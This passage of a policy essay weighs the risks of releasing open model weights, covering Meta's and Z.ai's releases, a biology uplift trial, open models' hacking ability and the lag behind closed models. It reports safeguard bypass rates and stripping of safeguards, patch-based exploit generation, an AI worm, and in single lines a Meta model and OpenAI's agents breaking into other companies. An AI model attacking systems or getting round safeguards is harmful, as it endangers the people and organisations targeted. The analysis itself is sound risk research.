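By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more guarded about open release, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta had already held back Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, after previewing it that April. It also spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. Wang's laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without releasing its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes this as a clean break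 with Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. According to *Life After Llama*, the closed release worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

Meta resumed open releases on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. The model has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Futurum Group, *Meta Reopens Its Models*), and Meta trained it by distillation from the closed Muse Spark. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta was partly trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

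On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. It announced the 816-billion-parameter model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). But it did not release the weights of Muse Wonder, a more advanced model it had just launched. Wang cited security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Withholding its best model puts Meta closer to Hinton's position than its rhetoric suggests.

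Zuckerberg set out this argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay that accompanied Muse Glimmer. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, point out that it appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Zuckerberg argues that safety comes from a balance of power. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would become fairer. He thinks wide access would also help cybersecurity, because defenders would have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models.

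The lawyer example supports wide access to AI but not the release of weights, because Meta could provide that access through a free closed service. Zuckerberg's treatment of biological weapons is weaker still. He admits that there are few precedents for judging the risk, and says that if harmful examples emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could do that for its next model, but not for one that people have already downloaded. His other proposed safeguards are tighter government control of dangerous physical materials and a new power for Meta's board to approve the safety criteria for releases.

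### The July 2026 letter and Ng's charge

By then much of the industry had come out in favour of open weights. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led the Trump administration to consider banning Chinese open models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral, responded on 24 July with an open letter, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Amazon, Google and OpenAI signed later. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reports more than 270 signatories by 3 August, not including Anthropic.

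The signatories concede more to Hinton than LeCun does. They accept that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they say that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights", because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" but do not specify when restrictions would be appropriate.

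A ban would cost many of them money. Forlini observes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies such as Replit, which builds its services on other firms' models, want cheaper models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, which he called protectionist and ineffective. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely".

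The letter also bears on Andrew Ng's charge that the leading closed laboratories spread fear so that governments will restrict their open competitors. Ng has sided with LeCun in the wider argument since 2023, when the two criticised the proposed six-month pause in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. In July 2026, when the laboratories had a good opportunity to press Washington to outlaw open competitors, OpenAI and Google signed the letter opposing this and Amodei spoke out against a ban. This counts against the strongest version of Ng's charge, but the laboratories could still benefit from milder rules. Amodei wants stronger safety testing for all models and an end to Chinese companies' distillation of American ones, and both measures would probably burden open developers more than Anthropic.

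The charge fits Hinton poorly because he no longer works for Google and has no obvious commercial interest in restricting Meta or Moonshot. Red Hot Cyber's *Geoffrey Hinton's shocking revelations* (2025), a second-hand report of a Financial Times interview, reports him as saying that he left Google mainly because of his age and his wish to enjoy retirement, though he took the opportunity to speak openly about the risks.

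## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Hinton and LeCun agree that some people will misuse published weights, but they disagree about how much harm a release adds and whether keeping weights closed still protects anyone. Most of the useful evidence dates from 2026, after both had settled their positions.

### How much a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what already exists. Suppose a gang attacks 100 small firms and would break into 10 of them with an open-weight model it already has, or 13 with a newly released one. The marginal risk of the release is three break-ins, even though the gang would use the new model for all 13. If the gang could have broken into 12 by tricking a closed model into helping, the release adds only one. If the firms use the new model to repair their software first, the total could fall below 10. Hinton's examples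 tend to give the total harm done with a released model and leave out the harm that would have happened without it.

The most direct evidence on viruses comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. A virus used in gene therapy stood in for a dangerous one. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally catch dangerous questions, so the AI group had something closer to a downloaded model than ordinary customers do.

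AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In June 2025, the month the trial began, Hinton claimed that AI already let near-beginners create new viruses. The trial is evidence against that claim for the models of the time.

The trial is much weaker evidence about later models, and it leaves some doubt even about those of 2025. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further through most of the procedures, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated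 that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have hindered people slightly, or it may have more than doubled their chances. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

Novices gained far more from AI on tasks they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The models seem to have provided a good deal of knowledge that beginners couldn't put into practice by hand, and better coaching or automated laboratories could narrow that gap. Both experiments compared AI with no AI, but a decision about releasing weights requires comparing the new model with the ones people can already get.

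In cybersecurity, a criminal needs little besides the model, and the evidence is more worrying. Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests, which found that the model could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, without human help. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but that defenders could benefit too.

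Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with free ones. But others without that interest found much the same. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

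The bypass rates matter less than they seem to, because people can remove the safeguards on any downloaded model. Better safeguards would have slowed serious attackers but not stopped them. Comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2, which criminals could already download, gives a better idea of the marginal risk than comparing it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never offered to the public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for real flaws. That is a large gain in capability in four months or less, though the test doesn't measure how many people are harmed.

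Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objected on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is the same kind of evidence as LeCun's remark that nothing really bad had come of Meta's models, and it has the same weakness. A month is short, and the developer of a downloaded model has no logs that could connect the model to an attack.

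By the end of that month Lambert was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he described a series of critical flaws, including PHP2Shell in the programming language PHP, as the moment when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize". But PHP2Shell is poor evidence against open weights. Security researchers found the flaws with OpenAI's and Google's models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), and reported them so PHP's developers could fix them. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass attacks.

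In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) gives reasons to expect less harm than the test scores suggest. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, and AI that helps with scams has been around for years without transforming crime. Like LeCun, Saxe thinks defenders have more resources than attackers. But he also expects attackers to prefer open models with the safety training removed over closed ones, where the developer can watch and block them. This supports Hinton's view of which models criminals would choose.

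Hinton has also cited University of Toronto research on an AI-driven computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. This research is relevant to releasing weights if such a worm can run on a downloaded model. A developer could cut off the account of a worm that relied on a closed model, but a worm that carried its own model could keep running on the machines it had captured.

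A repeat of the Hong trial could settle much of the biology question if it used 2026 models, several times as many people, and a group restricted to the open-weight models already available. In cybersecurity, besides counting attacks, investigators would have to establish which models the attackers had used and whether an older one would have worked as well.

### Whether scarcity still protects anyone

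Hinton's concession that it is "too late now" applies to models that people can already download. No open-weight model yet matches the newest closed models, and the capability lag measures how long open-weight models take to catch up. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

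These figures depend a good deal on the tests used. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reversed the order, putting GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards questions they have seen, so public tests probably overstate how capable open models are.

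OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months holds, an open-weight model will match Astra's hacking ability between mid-May and mid-June 2027. A four-month lag, the low end of the British estimate, would move that to mid-March. Both forecasts are uncertain because they depend on when a few companies release models and whether they keep publishing weights at all.

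Defenders can do a lot in six months if they have access to the closed model. Anthropic gave selected defenders early use of Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Getting the repairs onto people's machines is harder, as the blog post *a year to fix security* points out. Firefox's developers publish corrected code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the correction to work out the flaw. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases, and it produced working exploits that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. Finding a flaw early may therefore help attackers if the repair is slow to reach users.

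Defenders also have to be on the list. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, its questions triggered closed models' security filters, and it turned to an open model, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Saxe proposes making closed models' hacking abilities widely available, with monitoring, so that ordinary defenders also benefit from the lag. This would reduce the need for open weights in defence, but it would leave defenders dependent on the companies. A lag of a few months helps much less in biology, because a software update can't protect the public from a virus.

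A national rule may have little effect, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A US ban on publishing weights would not bind Z.ai, and a ban on using Chinese models would mostly affect law-abiding users. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers from a joint warning in June that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand no longer think anyone can keep the abilities of such models from bad actors.

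An American rule against publishing frontier weights could still preserve the months that defenders now have, even if it couldn't give them more. American companies have the strongest closed models, and if one of them published its best weights, the lag between closed and open models would disappear immediately.

US policy is unsettled. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that in August parts of the Trump administration leaned against open weights because the best ones come from China, but had not asked for a full ban. Lawfare repeats a claim by one anonymous source, described as close to the administration, that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. If true, this supports Ng's charge more than the laboratories' public statements do. In late September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight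 Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that what to do about open weights had received surprisingly little attention. He wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. CAISI tests Chinese models after their release. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights came out, too late to do more than warn people.

The next year should provide a fair test of whether limiting access to the most capable models still helps. When an open-weight model matches GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking, researchers can check how many of the serious flaws found with closed models remain on machines in use. The delay will have been worthwhile if defenders have fixed most of them. Otherwise, attackers will be able to exploit those flaws without paying to train a frontier model, the expense Hinton sees as a barrier to misuse.

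### Deciding model by model

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early case for a middle course. They accepted that open release had served software and most AI well, but argued that for some highly capable models the risks might outweigh the benefits. They recommended that developers assess each model before release, including what it could do after others fine-tuned it, and look for other ways to provide the benefits of openness, such as access for vetted researchers. Elizabeth Seger also said in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

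Thinking Machines Lab turned this approach into a procedure for its Inkling models in July 2026. It tested the models itself, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to find out the worst they could do. It then concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. For stronger models, it might release in stages, starting with a monitored service or with access for vetted defenders.

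Inkling was an easy case because it wasn't among the most capable models. Under this method, every dangerous release also makes the next one easier to justify. A model that can build exploits, for example, adds less risk now than it would have before GLM-5.3. The company says that a finding of no added risk isn't sufficient by itself, and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. But a developer that relied on marginal risk alone could match its competitors' increasingly dangerous releases without ever failing its own test.

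Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how short the stages can be. The company held back the weights for about two weeks for security checks and gave selected partners access first. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights. The delay was a change of practice, but two weeks leaves little time to repair software, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the extra work on safeguards achieved little.

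Separating dangerous abilities from general ones would help more if it worked. A developer could leave the relevant virology out of the training data and publish a model that is still good at law or Breton. Hacking is harder to remove because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, a skill defenders need, but the model's ability to exploit them rose much further than the company intended. Someone with the weights could also try to restore a missing ability by fine-tuning. Researchers are working on models that resist this, but a recent preprint found that no current approach withstands every attack, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*.

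*Open Questions On Open Weights* recommends waiting instead. It argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react quickly to them, and that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective. On this view, a small attack would bring restrictions in time to prevent a large one. The post concedes that AI may advance too fast for a small attack to come first. Another problem is that restrictions would apply only to later models. The model that helped with the first attack would still be on people's computers, and they could keep improving the tools around it.

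Hinton could probably accept a model-by-model rule, since he supported SB 1047 and has called for testing before release. He would presumably want someone other than the developer to make the final decision, and he would want the tests to assume that people will strip out the safeguards. LeCun could accept voluntary testing and a short period of early access for defenders, since neither stops research. He would find it harder to accept a government licence or an open-ended delay, because either could leave the best models with a few companies. The two would still disagree about what to do when tests are inconclusive, as they often will be for a new frontier model.

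That disagreement would narrow if a developer showed convincingly that a dangerous ability can be kept out of a strong model. To test this, the developer would publish the model's full weights, and outside teams would try to restore the ability on a realistic criminal's budget. If they failed, or if restoring it cost as much as getting it elsewhere, Hinton would have much less reason to object to the release.
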